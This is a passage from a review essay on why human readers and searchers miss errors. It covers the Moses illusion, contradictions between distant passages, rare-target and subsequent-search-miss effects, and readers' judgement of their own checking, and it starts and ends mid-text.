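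However, some of the gains in detection may have occurred because readers became more willing to reject any statement, whether true or false. The table compares focus with other changes researchers have tried, and includes how often readers rejected material without errors.

| Change | Faulty items accepted without it | Faulty items accepted with it | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the wrong name instead of another word (Brédart and Modolo) | 34% | 9% | Not measured |
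| Wrong name in capitals (Kamas and colleagues) | 34% | 25% | Rose from 4% to 6–9% |
| Looking for errors without also answering the questions (Kamas and colleagues) | 37% | 38% | Rose from 5% to 11% |
| Up to €12 for correct answers (Speckmann and Unkelbach) | 45% | 39% | Stayed at 11% |
| A preceding question about what sets the wrong name apart (Kamas and colleagues) | 42% | 30% | No shift in criterion |

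Drawing attention to the doubtful word seems to be the most effective remedy, but Brédart and Modolo had no true versions of the same statements for comparison, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from readers becoming more willing to reject any statement. Kamas and colleagues did include error-free versions when they tested capitals, and concluded that capitals made readers slightly more sensitive to errors and also more willing to reject any question. Even the small gain in sensitivity is doubtful, because they measured it with A′, which can change even when only willingness to reject changes. When d′ is calculated from their average rates instead, capitals lowered it from 1.70 to 1.65 in one experiment and raised it from 1.83 to 1.97 in the other. Capitals can also be used only when someone already knows which word to doubt.

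In Kamas's experiment, participants who could concentrate on finding errors accepted as many faulty questions as people who also had to answer the questions. The first group only had to label each question as normal or distorted, and they took longer to do it. They rejected a larger share of the faulty questions, but they had no "don't know" option, and they also rejected more sound questions.

Two experiments with 613 German students tested the effect of money. Some students gained up to 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while others received a flat fee. Those who stood to gain most fell for the illusion slightly less often than those paid a flat fee, but they didn't give significantly more correct answers. They chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing. When someone checking a document says "I'm not sure", that could still be useful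 if a colleague then looks into it.

The last row of the table shows that an earlier question can reduce the illusion. Just before the ark question, some participants answered a question about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted. This made them less likely to miss the error, but no readier to reject questions in general. A question about something the two men have in common, such as which religions study the story, made almost no difference. Partial matching explains this well, because the distinguishing question brings to mind a feature that doesn't fit the ark. A checker could try something similar by stopping at each important name and asking what that person is known for, though this would be slow in a long report.

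Making the text harder to read is a less promising idea. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that a hard-to-read font reduced the Moses illusion but also reduced correct answers to questions that contained no error.

### Good-enough processing

In 2002 Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro proposed that people normally build an interpretation that is good enough for their purpose, without working out what every word contributes. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, divides the proposal into three claims: readers leave ambiguities unresolved, rely on rules of thumb instead of a full grammatical analysis, and process a text deeply only if the task requires it.

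Some of the evidence comes from passive sentences. When Ferreira asked people who did the biting in "The dog was bitten by the man", many said the dog. They may have assumed that the first noun names the one acting, or that dogs bite men rather than the reverse. Both assumptions give the same wrong answer here. *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences* notes that such misreadings tend to agree with what is plausible. This is a problem for fact-checking, because a true but surprising sentence and a false but plausible one may leave a reader with the same impression.

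Other evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong analysis that they later have to give up. In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", most people first take Anna to be dressing the baby. But "played" needs a subject, which must be the baby, so Anna dressed herself. Yet when asked afterwards whether Anna dressed the baby, people often say yes.

Researchers disagree about why. One possibility is that readers never finish the new analysis. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* favours later work suggesting that they do, but that the first interpretation lingers in memory. By contrast, an experiment in *Online revision process in clause-boundary garden-path sentences* found that readers hadn't made the ambiguous noun the subject of the main clause, even after the sentence made clear that it was. A Czech study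 that Frances reviews found that garden-path sentences also led to more wrong answers about things that no analysis of the sentence would suggest, which may mean that such sentences are just confusing.

Frances found 531 works that cited the 2002 paper by late 2022, but only 21 had tested its claims directly in healthy adults. She considers the evidence mixed. For example, people read "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated" faster than similar sentences in which it is clear who did the scratching, which suggests that they didn't bother to decide who did. But when other researchers fitted statistical models to the same data, they concluded that readers seldom leave such ambiguities unresolved.

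Good-enough processing is also hard to define. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* asks what would count as good enough for a sentence as simple as "The girl pushed the boy". A reader who thinks the boy did the pushing has clearly not understood enough. If the push injured the boy, it is less clear whether a reader who remembers only that the girl injured him has understood enough. Without an independent standard, a researcher can describe almost any error as the result of good-enough processing.

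The claim about task demands matters most for checkers, but the Moses experiments only partly support it. People do better when they judge statements than when they answer questions, and better when they take their time. But Speckmann and Unkelbach gave students a task that required them to notice errors and paid them to do it, and those offered the most money still fell for 39% of the faulty questions. The researchers conclude that avoiding effort isn't the main cause. Readers who are willing to think hard still need something to show them which sentences to examine closely.

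### Correcting the writer's slips

Gibson and colleagues proposed the noisy-channel account in 2013. It explains many of the same misses as sensible corrections, and it underlies the rational inference that Huang and Staub favour. A writer who means "Noah" could easily write "Moses" by mistake but is unlikely to write "Nixon". A reader who answers "two" has therefore answered the question that the writer probably meant to ask.

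Both accounts therefore explain why closely related names pass. On the good-enough account, the reader never works out exactly what the sentence says, whereas on the noisy-channel account, the reader weighs the wording against alternatives and settles on a better one. This correction would have to happen without the reader noticing, because participants told to report errors still miss them. Reder and Kusbit's reading times fit a hidden correction slightly better, since readers if anything spent longer on the wrong names they missed. But they may have been struggling with those questions for other reasons.

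Passive sentences could distinguish between the accounts. A reader who takes "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man has to suppose that the writer changed the verb and added two words, or swapped the two nouns. Those are bigger slips than leaving out "to", so on the noisy-channel account readers should seldom correct such passives. On the good-enough account, the number of changes is irrelevant and the misreading should be common. Ferreira found many misreadings of this kind, but Gibson and colleagues found that their readers mostly took implausible passives literally. They used different tasks, so their conflicting results don't show which account is right.

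A more useful test for document checking would put the same false statements into a clean text and into one full of small slips. If readers correct for noise, as the noisy-channel account holds, the slips should make them more forgiving, and they should miss more of the false statements. Gibson and colleagues found such an effect with single sentences, where readers took fewer implausible sentences literally when other sentences contained grammatical errors. The good-enough account holds that depth of reading depends on the task, so the slips should remind readers to be careful, and they should miss fewer. The answer matters for AI-generated documents, which usually contain few spelling or grammar mistakes. On the noisy-channel account, the lack of mistakes should make readers take an odd statement literally and so be more likely to notice that it is false. On the good-enough account, it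 removes one of the few signs that the text needs checking.

### How missed errors become answers

A false statement that a reader misses can also affect what the reader says later. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories that contained true and false statements, then gave them a general-knowledge test. Readers repeated errors from the stories as answers, including errors about facts that most people know. They also tended to think they had known these answers before reading the stories.

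Fazio and colleagues (2013) tested participants' general knowledge two weeks before they read stories containing errors, to find out whether knowing a fact protected them from being misled. Someone might correctly answer that Edison invented the light bulb, then read a story that credited Franklin. On the final test, participants gave some of the stories' errors as answers to questions they had previously got right, even when they had been highly confident. The stories misled them about as much on facts they had known as on facts they hadn't.

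Repetition can have a similar effect on belief. In another study by Fazio and colleagues (2015), participants rated statements as truer if they had seen them before, even when the statements were false and they knew enough to reject them. A rater may therefore find a false claim more convincing if it recurs across versions of an AI-generated answer.

Some obvious remedies don't work. Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned readers that the stories contained errors, but they later repeated just as many. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for checking, didn't help either. When Fazio and Marsh (2008) presented the stories more slowly, readers repeated more errors, apparently because the extra time helped them remember the false statements rather than question them.

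Marking errors during reading did help. Marsh and Fazio asked some participants to press a key whenever they noticed an error, and these readers later repeated fewer, though still some, of the stories' errors. Marking may work better than a warning because it requires a decision about particular sentences, while a reader can agree with a warning and then forget it. A rater who gives a long document a single score isn't prompted to make such decisions while reading.

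Expertise helps too, within limits. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions with errors from both fields, such as one asking which American state the forty-niners searched for oil in (they were looking for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the error was in bold and underlined.

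The story experiments may overstate the danger for people who check documents, because readers expect fiction to contain things that aren't true and have little reason to object, whereas someone checking a report has been told that accuracy matters. But a report presents its claims as facts, and most of them are probably correct, which gives the reader good reason to believe the rest.

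## Why contradictions between distant passages go unnoticed

Readers can check a sentence against what they already know or against what they read earlier in the text. General knowledge doesn't include how many schools the council tested, so a reader can notice that "ten schools" conflicts with "twelve" only by comparing the two parts of the notice. Psychologists treat this comparison as part of comprehension monitoring, which means keeping track of how well one understands a text and acting when understanding fails.

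Conflicts with earlier text seem to disturb readers less than conflicts with what they already know. Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018), in *Validation*, compared the two and found that conflicts with knowledge had longer and more widespread effects on reading. Working memory capacity made no difference to either.

People may also fall back on their own knowledge when asked to look for contradictions. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, asked 36 students to find the sentence, if any, that conflicted with the rest of a paragraph. When a paragraph contained no planted contradiction, only 29% correctly said so. Many of the others objected to statements they believed to be untrue, such as a reference to serfs in Moslem society.

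### Early experiments with planted contradictions

Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, studied children in the third to sixth grades, aged roughly 8 to 12. She had them repeat sentences aloud so that both conflicting statements would be in mind at once, and warned them that there was a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, children must store the information, draw any necessary inferences, recall both statements and compare them. The children were capable of these steps but didn't take them spontaneously.

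Adults did poorly too. In *Comprehension monitoring*, Baker (1979) gave college students six passages, each containing a contradiction, an unclear reference or a connecting word that didn't fit the logic. The students read the passages without knowing about the problems, then Baker told them and let them reread. According to Baker and Anderson, the students correctly identified only 38% of the problems, though many had explained a problem away or thought it too trivial to matter. That figure covers all three kinds of problem, so the rate for contradictions alone may differ.

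In their main experiment, Baker and Anderson recorded what 90 students did as they each read three passages about world history on a computer. The students saw one sentence at a time and could go back within a paragraph. One passage contradicted itself on a main point, another contradicted itself on a detail, and the third had no contradiction. In one passage, for example, a sentence said all industries were privately owned, and the next said the government owned the textile industry.

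Students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with earlier ones. When a detail contradicted the previous sentence, 16% went straight back to check, compared with 6% when there was no conflict. For main points, the figures were 31% and 7.5%.

Afterwards, the students saw the key paragraphs again, learned that some contained contradictions, and had to choose the faulty sentence, if there was one. About two-thirds of their answers were correct. Of the students who located a contradiction, just under two-thirds said they had noticed it while reading. If their accounts are right, they noticed only about four in ten contradictions while reading, even though the conflicting sentences were next to each other or in the same paragraph.

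Baker and Anderson had warned half the students to look for contradictions. The warning did not change how long they read, how often they looked back or how many contradictions they noticed. Perhaps all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions. If so, a warning might still help someone who would otherwise skim a report.

Good checkers were also hard to identify. Only 25% of the students answered correctly for all three passages, slightly fewer than the 30% expected if each answer had an independent two-in-three chance of being correct. This may be partly because suspicious readers do well on the two faulty passages but badly on the sound one.

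### How an earlier statement comes back to mind

Suppose the council's notice is now a fifty-page report. Page 3 says, "The council tested the drinking water at twelve schools." Page 40 says, "The council has written to parents at all ten schools that it tested." By page 40, few readers will be thinking about the sentence on page 3, so most will notice the contradiction only if something reminds them of that sentence.

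The RI-Val model, by the psychologists Edward O'Brien and Anne Cook, describes how this could happen. It is named after three processes, resonance, integration and validation, which Frick and Schüler (2026) explain in *Validation of illustrated texts*. In resonance, the sentence on page 40 activates related information in memory, from earlier in the text or from general knowledge. "Council", "schools" and "tested" are all cues for the sentence on page 3. If page 40 instead mentioned "all ten sites in the programme", it would share fewer words and ideas with page 3 and be less likely to activate the earlier sentence.

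In integration, the reader links the new statement to whatever has become active. Validation then compares the features of the linked ideas, but only for a rough match. This is similar to the partial matching that lets "Moses" pass for "Noah". "Ten" and "twelve" are both plausible numbers of schools for a council to test, so the reader may accept the link. "Two hundred" would probably be easier to catch.

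All three processes overlap and run without deliberate effort. They may still be running when the reader moves on to the next sentence. Readers move on once they feel they have understood well enough, a point O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold.

Much of the evidence comes from a method that Albrecht and O'Brien used in 1993, in which a character does something that conflicts with an earlier description. In a later example from Frick and Schüler, two friends in a park watch some men playing either chess or a card game. After a passage about other things, one friend wants to go back to the chess game. Readers typically take longer over that sentence and the next if the men had been playing cards. Because the passage in between mentions neither game, the slowdown suggests that the earlier description has come back to mind.

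Readers can also become more careful after coming across an inconsistency. In the experiments in *Text-Based Manipulation of the Coherence Threshold* (2021), people who had just done so slowed down more at a later, unrelated oddity. The effect survived a pause in reading but disappeared after a complete break between passages that included a comprehension question. A reader who finds a contradiction in a report may therefore be more alert for a while, though a new section or another task could end that alertness. The experiments measured reading times, so they don't show that the more careful readers would have reported more errors.

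### Slower reading without awareness

Readers who slow down at a contradiction often can't report it. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (*Text validation*, 2023) first confirmed that contradictions in a set of texts slowed readers down. When they then asked people to judge whether sentences in these texts were consistent with what came before, people overlooked almost half of the contradictions.

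Frick and Schüler repeated this judgment task online with 180 adults and 20 short stories, including the one about chess. Each story had about 16 sentences, and its consistent and inconsistent versions differed by a single word. Participants judged every sentence against everything before it, so they were looking for contradictions the whole time, but they still caught only 57% of them. They also wrongly flagged about 4% of the corresponding sentences in the consistent versions.

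Inattention doesn't easily explain this result, because the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Seven of the remaining participants judged every sentence consistent, but excluding them too would raise the hit rate only to about 59%.

Forgetting can't explain all the misses either. After the last story, the researchers asked which game the men had been playing. For the contradictory stories without pictures, 78% of answers included what the text had originally said (here, the card game), either alone or together with the later version. Only 22% of answers left it out, yet participants had missed 44% of the contradictions in these stories, so in at least half of the misses they could still pick out the earlier fact. Some may have guessed it, since there were only four options.

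Singer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by turning the critical sentences into direct questions. People then did about as well when the sentence conflicted with the text as when it agreed. This suggests that they had stored the earlier information but hadn't used it when they judged the sentence. A checker might therefore catch more contradictions by asking "How many schools did the council test?" than by asking whether page 40 seems consistent. It is uncertain whether this would work across forty pages, because the reader would still have to remember the answer or know where to look.

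Singer and colleagues propose that readers may slow down at a contradiction and still call the sentence consistent because validation can detect a conflict without the reader becoming aware of it. Richter and Maier divide the process into two steps. The first is automatic and only registers the conflict. In the second, the reader consciously tries to resolve it. This takes effort, and whether it happens depends partly on the reader's goals.

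Alternatively, readers may feel some doubt but not enough to object. Frick and Schüler's average rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.8, so participants were reluctant to call a sentence inconsistent. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 83% of the contradictions but wrongly flagged about one sound sentence in six. Confidence ratings could help distinguish weak suspicion from complete unawareness, which a choice between "consistent" and "inconsistent" can't do.

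Time spent on a sentence is a poor sign that the reader has found a problem in it. In Baker and Anderson's experiment, students who read the contradictory sentences more slowly were no more likely to identify them afterwards.

Illustrations didn't help. Participants caught 58% of the contradictions when a drawing showed the earlier fact and 56% when it didn't. They missed even more when only a drawing contradicted the later sentence. Readers could also miss a conflict between a chart and the text of a report, although a chart is usually more central to the argument than an illustration is.

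### When one statement outweighs the other

Readers may also settle on an interpretation that gives little weight to one of two contradictory statements. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, then asked them to recall the text. Many had failed to notice the contradiction, and these readers often remembered only one of the statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away.

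Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with Kintsch's construction-integration model. In this model, a reader first builds a loose network of statements from the text and related knowledge. Statements that support each other then become more active, and contradictory ones suppress each other, until the network settles. Readers normally give important statements more weight, but if a reader gives them far too much, a statement that conflicts with the overall interpretation may lose almost all its activation. The reader then no longer has two competing claims to compare.

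By this account, people who miss contradictions understand texts normally but trust their own interpretation or prior beliefs too much. A confident summary at the start of a long report could encourage this. A reader who has read in the summary that the water is safe may give little weight to a later table showing high levels of lead.

Different memory tests may explain why Otero and Kintsch's results seem to conflict with those of Singer and colleagues, whose readers apparently still knew the earlier fact. Otero and Kintsch asked people to recall the text unaided, which is harder than answering a direct question. Readers could remember a statement too weakly to produce it in free recall but well enough to answer a question about it. Poor recall also doesn't prove suppression, since some readers may never have taken in both statements.

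Like other false statements, a contradiction may be easier to miss when it isn't the main point of its sentence. Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, note that readers may overlook an inaccurate idea when the sentence takes it for granted. The phrase "all ten schools that it tested", for example, takes for granted that the number tested was ten.

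### What distance does

There is little direct evidence that contradictions are harder to spot when the passages are further apart, though it seems obvious that they should be. Shafto cites work by Zabrucky and colleagues in which older adults were as good as young adults at noticing surface errors and conflicts with general knowledge, but worse at noticing contradictions within the text, especially when they had to combine sentences that weren't next to each other. This suggests that separation makes the task harder for older readers, but it doesn't show how detection changes as the gap grows.

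The amount of text before a contradiction may affect whether readers notice it, even when the contradictory sentences are adjacent. In *The illusion of knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein asked readers to search for contradictions between adjacent sentences. Some readers missed them and still rated their understanding as high, particularly often when the sentences were at the end of a three-paragraph text. Because the measure counts only misses combined with a high rating, this pattern could reflect greater confidence as well as poorer detection.

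The experiments on reading times and awareness placed contradictory passages much closer together than they might be in a report. In Frick and Schüler's stories, an average of 69 words separated the critical section from the contradiction. At 500 words a page, the gap between pages 3 and 40 is about 18,500 words, or nearly 270 times as long. None of the experiments described here tested a gap close to that length, so applying their hit rates to a fifty-page document would be guesswork.

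Readers probably miss more contradictions over such a gap. Only one earlier passage in the story about the park describes a game, but dozens of sentences in the council's report may mention schools and tests, and the sentence on page 40 could remind the reader of any of them. The reader also can't make up for a failure of memory by comparing every sentence with every other. A 16-sentence story has 120 pairs of sentences, while a fifty-page report with 25 sentences a page has about 780,000.

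Other features of long documents should help readers notice contradictions. A report may repeat an important figure many times, so readers are more likely to remember it than a word they saw once in a story. Readers can also turn back or search for "schools", whereas Frick and Schüler's participants saw one sentence at a time. But a search helps only if the reader already suspects an error or has decided to check every number. A contradiction about a detail mentioned only twice, in different words, is probably the hardest to find.

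To measure the effect of distance, researchers could keep the second of two contradictory statements on page 40 and put the first on page 39 for some readers, page 20 for others and page 3 for the rest. Everyone would reach the contradiction after reading about the same amount, so fatigue couldn't explain a difference between the groups. A control version without the contradiction would show how often readers objected to the sentence on page 40 anyway. Asking readers about the first statement afterwards would help to show whether those who missed the contradiction had forgotten that statement or had remembered it but not compared it with the second.

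## How rare errors and a first find cut the search short

Nobody can compare 780,000 pairs of sentences, so a checker has to stop at some point without knowing whether any errors remain. Deciding when to stop is easy only for someone who knows how many errors there are. In the experiment in *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, participants knew that each display held at most three targets, so they could safely stop after finding three. If they had found fewer, they had to inspect every item to be sure none remained.

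When people don't know how many targets there are, they stop searching once it no longer seems worthwhile. Psychologists call this point the quitting threshold, and it depends partly on how quickly earlier targets turned up. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which researchers used an eye tracker to add a target to a display without participants noticing. When targets appeared after two seconds, participants spent over three seconds less searching displays with no target than in a control experiment, a reduction of 25%. They also looked at fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. A reader who finds several misspellings in the first minute might likewise expect errors to be easy to see and move on too soon, but this is an inference from searches of pictures.

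### Rare targets

In most laboratory searches, at least half the displays contain a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how well people search when targets are rare. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects, a rough imitation of x-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect.

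Wolfe and colleagues suggested that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to give up sooner and sooner. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the tool, but only after they had pressed the "no" key. They gave 20 young adults a similar search and let half of them take back their previous answer by pressing another key.

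| Displays with a tool | Missed by the group that couldn't correct | Missed by the other group before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, participants corrected nearly two-thirds of their misses. The remaining rise in the miss rate, from 4% to 10%, was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected.

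Signal detection measures can't distinguish answering too fast from being cautious about reporting a tool. For the group that couldn't correct its answers, the average rates give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 3.7 both when tools were common and when they were rarest, while the criterion (reluctance to report a tool) rises from about 0.6 to 1.4, as it would if people had only become more cautious. The other group's corrections suggest, however, that many of these people had noticed the tool and answered too fast.

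Slips are a poor explanation for missed rare targets in harder searches. With x-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted despite attempts to prevent hasty answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies in 2007, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

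Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separate two decisions: whether the item in view is a target, and whether to keep looking. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one and took less time to decide that there was none. Their sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to report a target didn't change. The rise in misses can therefore reflect a stricter criterion and earlier quitting. Motor slips can also contribute, mostly in easy, rapid searches.

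Earlier quitting can't explain the effect when people monitor a continuously changing display, because there are no separate displays to leave. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the cause in how people respond to each item. Mind wandering is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays and concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering". But if mind wandering caused most of the extra misses, d′ should usually fall as targets become rarer, and Wolfe and Van Wert found no such fall.

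Target frequency also affects sustained monitoring. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to any that lasted 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. These targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. Sensitivity (d′) was higher when targets were more frequent. Detection still declined over time, as d′ fell and participants became more reluctant to respond. The researchers concluded that modest changes in frequency make little difference to the decline, but even their rarest targets were ten times as common as Wolfe's.

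A particular kind of target can also be rare when targets in general are not. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the same type of target more often when it was rare relative to the others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a much larger gap in an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

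Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Cancer is present in only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study in which prevalence did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

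Rarity can also make people more willing to report something. In 2018, Levari and colleagues found that as threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to count more ambiguous cases as threatening or unethical. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, examine whether feedback explains why rarity sometimes raises people's threshold for reporting and sometimes lowers it. If it does, document checkers, who seldom learn what they missed, might begin to object to trivial things in a nearly clean report. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback and still missed more tools when tools were rare.

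### Misses after a first find

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that finding one abnormality in an image made them more likely to overlook another. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that readers felt satisfied after the first find and stopped looking. Psychologists now prefer "subsequent search miss", which doesn't assume a cause. Such misses can account for up to a third of certain radiological reading errors, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

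A second target may go unnoticed because it is hard to see, so experimenters have to test the same target with and without another one. Around 1990, Berbaum and colleagues did this with pairs of chest x-rays that showed the same real abnormality, with an artificial nodule added to one of them. If radiologists were worse at detecting the real abnormality when the nodule was present, the nodule must have interfered.

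Psychologists later used simpler displays, such as Ts among Ls, and looked only at cases where people had found the easier target first. They compared how often people then found the harder target with how often they found it when it was the only target. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) show in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that this comparison can make it seem that finding one target causes people to miss another, even when it doesn't.

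In their example, people find a hard target 65% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, and finding one does not affect finding the other. Out of 1,000 displays with both, they find both in 585 and only the easy one in 315. Suppose they find the easy target first in 468 of the 585 (80%). The usual calculation divides 468 by 783 (the sum of 468 and 315) and gives a detection rate of 60% for the hard target, five points below the true 65%. This drop arises only because the calculation leaves out the 117 displays in which people found the hard target first, mostly those where it was easiest to see.

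When Becker and colleagues corrected for this in two sets of their own data, the effect was no longer significant. In data that Adamo, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff had published in 2019, the effect became smaller but remained significant. Adamo and colleagues' review compares four ways of measuring the effect in those 2019 data. It reports the results as Cohen's d, which here is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the loss across people. A method used by Cain, Adamo and Mitroff in 2013, which keeps only displays where people found the easy target first, gives 1.63. Comparing each display with a matching one that contains only the hard target lowers this to 1.50. Becker's correction gives 0.95, and an earlier method that ignored the order of the finds gives 0.93. The corrected effect is still large, but the 2013 method gives a value about 70% higher.

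The measure of subsequent misses can also change when people are no worse at finding both targets, because it depends partly on how often they find a target that is alone. In the experiment in *Great expectations*, the instructions led one group to expect more targets than the other. The groups found both targets in 53% and 56% of the displays that had two, but their subsequent-miss scores differed significantly.

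Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, ran a test with both matched images and Becker's correction. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, and asked 60 untrained adults and 18 radiologists to find them. Some scenes had both an easy-to-see face and a hard-to-see one, while others had only one of the two. Participants had to average no more than 30 seconds a scene. The table shows how often they found the hard face.

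| | Alone | With an easy face | After finding the easy face: expected if it had no effect | After finding the easy face: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adults | 58.3% | 48.1% | 55.4% | 46.2% |
| Radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 47.4% |

After the correction, a first find lowered detection by about nine percentage points in untrained adults and 19 in radiologists. The radiologists' figure is imprecise because each saw only six scenes with two faces. The effect doesn't appear in every search. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports no such effect in a standard-design experiment in which people searched for categories of object.

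### Satisfaction, similarity and memory

If people miss things because the first find satisfies them, they should spend less time searching after it. Berbaum and colleagues found in 1991 that radiologists spent as long on x-rays with an added nodule as on those without one. This doesn't rule out a shorter search, because the total includes time spent examining and reporting the nodule. In a later study of chest scans, each made up of many slices, radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others.

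Excluding reporting time, Hollingworth and colleagues' untrained participants searched for 16.5 seconds on average when they missed a hard face that was alone, and for only 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the hard one. Participants who usually kept searching for longer after a find had a smaller subsequent-miss effect, but the correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the effect between people.

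Eye movements suggest that early stopping isn't the only cause. Adamo and colleagues report that in searches for letters, people never looked at the second target in about half of the subsequent misses. In one x-ray study, however, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. More time to search the rest of the image wouldn't necessarily help someone recognise an abnormality they have already looked at.

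One reason people may miss a second target is perceptual set: finding one target prepares them to see others like it. In a simulated luggage search with nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item, people missed fewer second targets when these shared a colour or category with the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set can't be the full explanation.

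The first target may also use up attention or working memory that the search needs. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer later targets when the first one disappeared as soon as they found it. They concluded that people no longer had to keep it in memory, but its disappearance also removed a possible visual distraction. Clutter around a target made people more likely to miss it when it was the second target but not when it was the only one, which also supports this explanation.

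Some of this interference is very brief. People are worse at identifying a target they see 200 to 500 milliseconds after another, a lapse known as the attentional blink. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through only a word or two in that time, so the blink could make them miss an error right beside a typo but not one in the next paragraph.

Adamo and colleagues try to explain these findings together by proposing that the first target stays active in memory as a model of what to look for. This model would make similar targets easier to find, take up memory and fade with time. They describe the theory as largely untested, and early stopping has only a minor role in it. Hollingworth's results suggest that early stopping matters more than that, at least under time pressure and when targets are well camouflaged.

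### Whether either effect occurs in text

Ahr found that proofreaders caught the smallest share of typing errors when there were few, which is the most direct evidence of a prevalence effect in text. But even his version with the fewest errors had about one a page, and he didn't test false claims or contradictions.

The evidence for subsequent misses in text is weaker. In Fregnan's code-review experiment, developers were less likely to find the discount error when its file came last, and having already found the defect in the first file may have contributed to this. But every version contained both defects, so the effect of a first find can't be separated from the effect of file position. A direct test would put the same false claim after an obvious typo for some readers and after a sentence without errors for others, then compare how often each group marked the claim and how long they spent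 on the rest of the page.

How finding one error affects the search for others is hard to predict. People who find "labratory" in the council's notice might look for more misspellings and pay less attention to whether lead is lighter than aluminium. The perceptual-set results suggest this, as does Schotter's finding that proofreaders looking for nonwords gave no extra attention to whether words fit. But a typo is also a sign that the writer was careless, whereas one suspicious object in a picture of a suitcase may reveal little about the rest. Readers in the coherence-threshold experiments became more careful after an inconsistency, the opposite of the satisfaction-of-search effect.

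Stopping also works differently in text, because most readers continue to the end of a page whatever they have found. Quitting early would mostly mean skimming or leaving a sentence before understanding its claim. Motor slips should matter less, because readers don't have to press a key to pass each correct sentence and can go back to mark an error they noticed a moment too late.

Rarity may do more harm in documents because some kinds of error are harder to search for than others. In *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When both kinds of target were equally common, they missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. When only a fifth of the targets came from the categories, they missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category targets. A checker can know in advance what a misspelled client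 name would look like, but "any false statement" is a far broader category than the ones in this experiment. If the result carries over to reading, false statements will be especially easy to miss in a document where most of the errors are typos.

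## How well readers can judge their own checking

A checker who can't know how many errors remain has to rely partly on a feeling that the job is done. That feeling is useful only if people have it more often after a thorough check than after a poor one. In Glenberg and colleagues' experiment, readers searched for contradictions and also rated how well they had understood each text, which allows a rough comparison between the feeling and the result.

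Each of the 94 students read three short texts on subjects such as the Black Death. First, an experimenter read out a practice text and pointed out its two contradictions. The students then had unlimited time and could see the whole text. In two of their three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. One text described frequent changes in people's preferences for parties and candidates, then offered an explanation for "this stability". The students noted any contradictory sentences, explained the conflict and rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues called it an illusion of knowing when a student missed a contradiction but gave a high rating of 3 or 4.

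| Text | Contradictions missed | Missed with a high rating |
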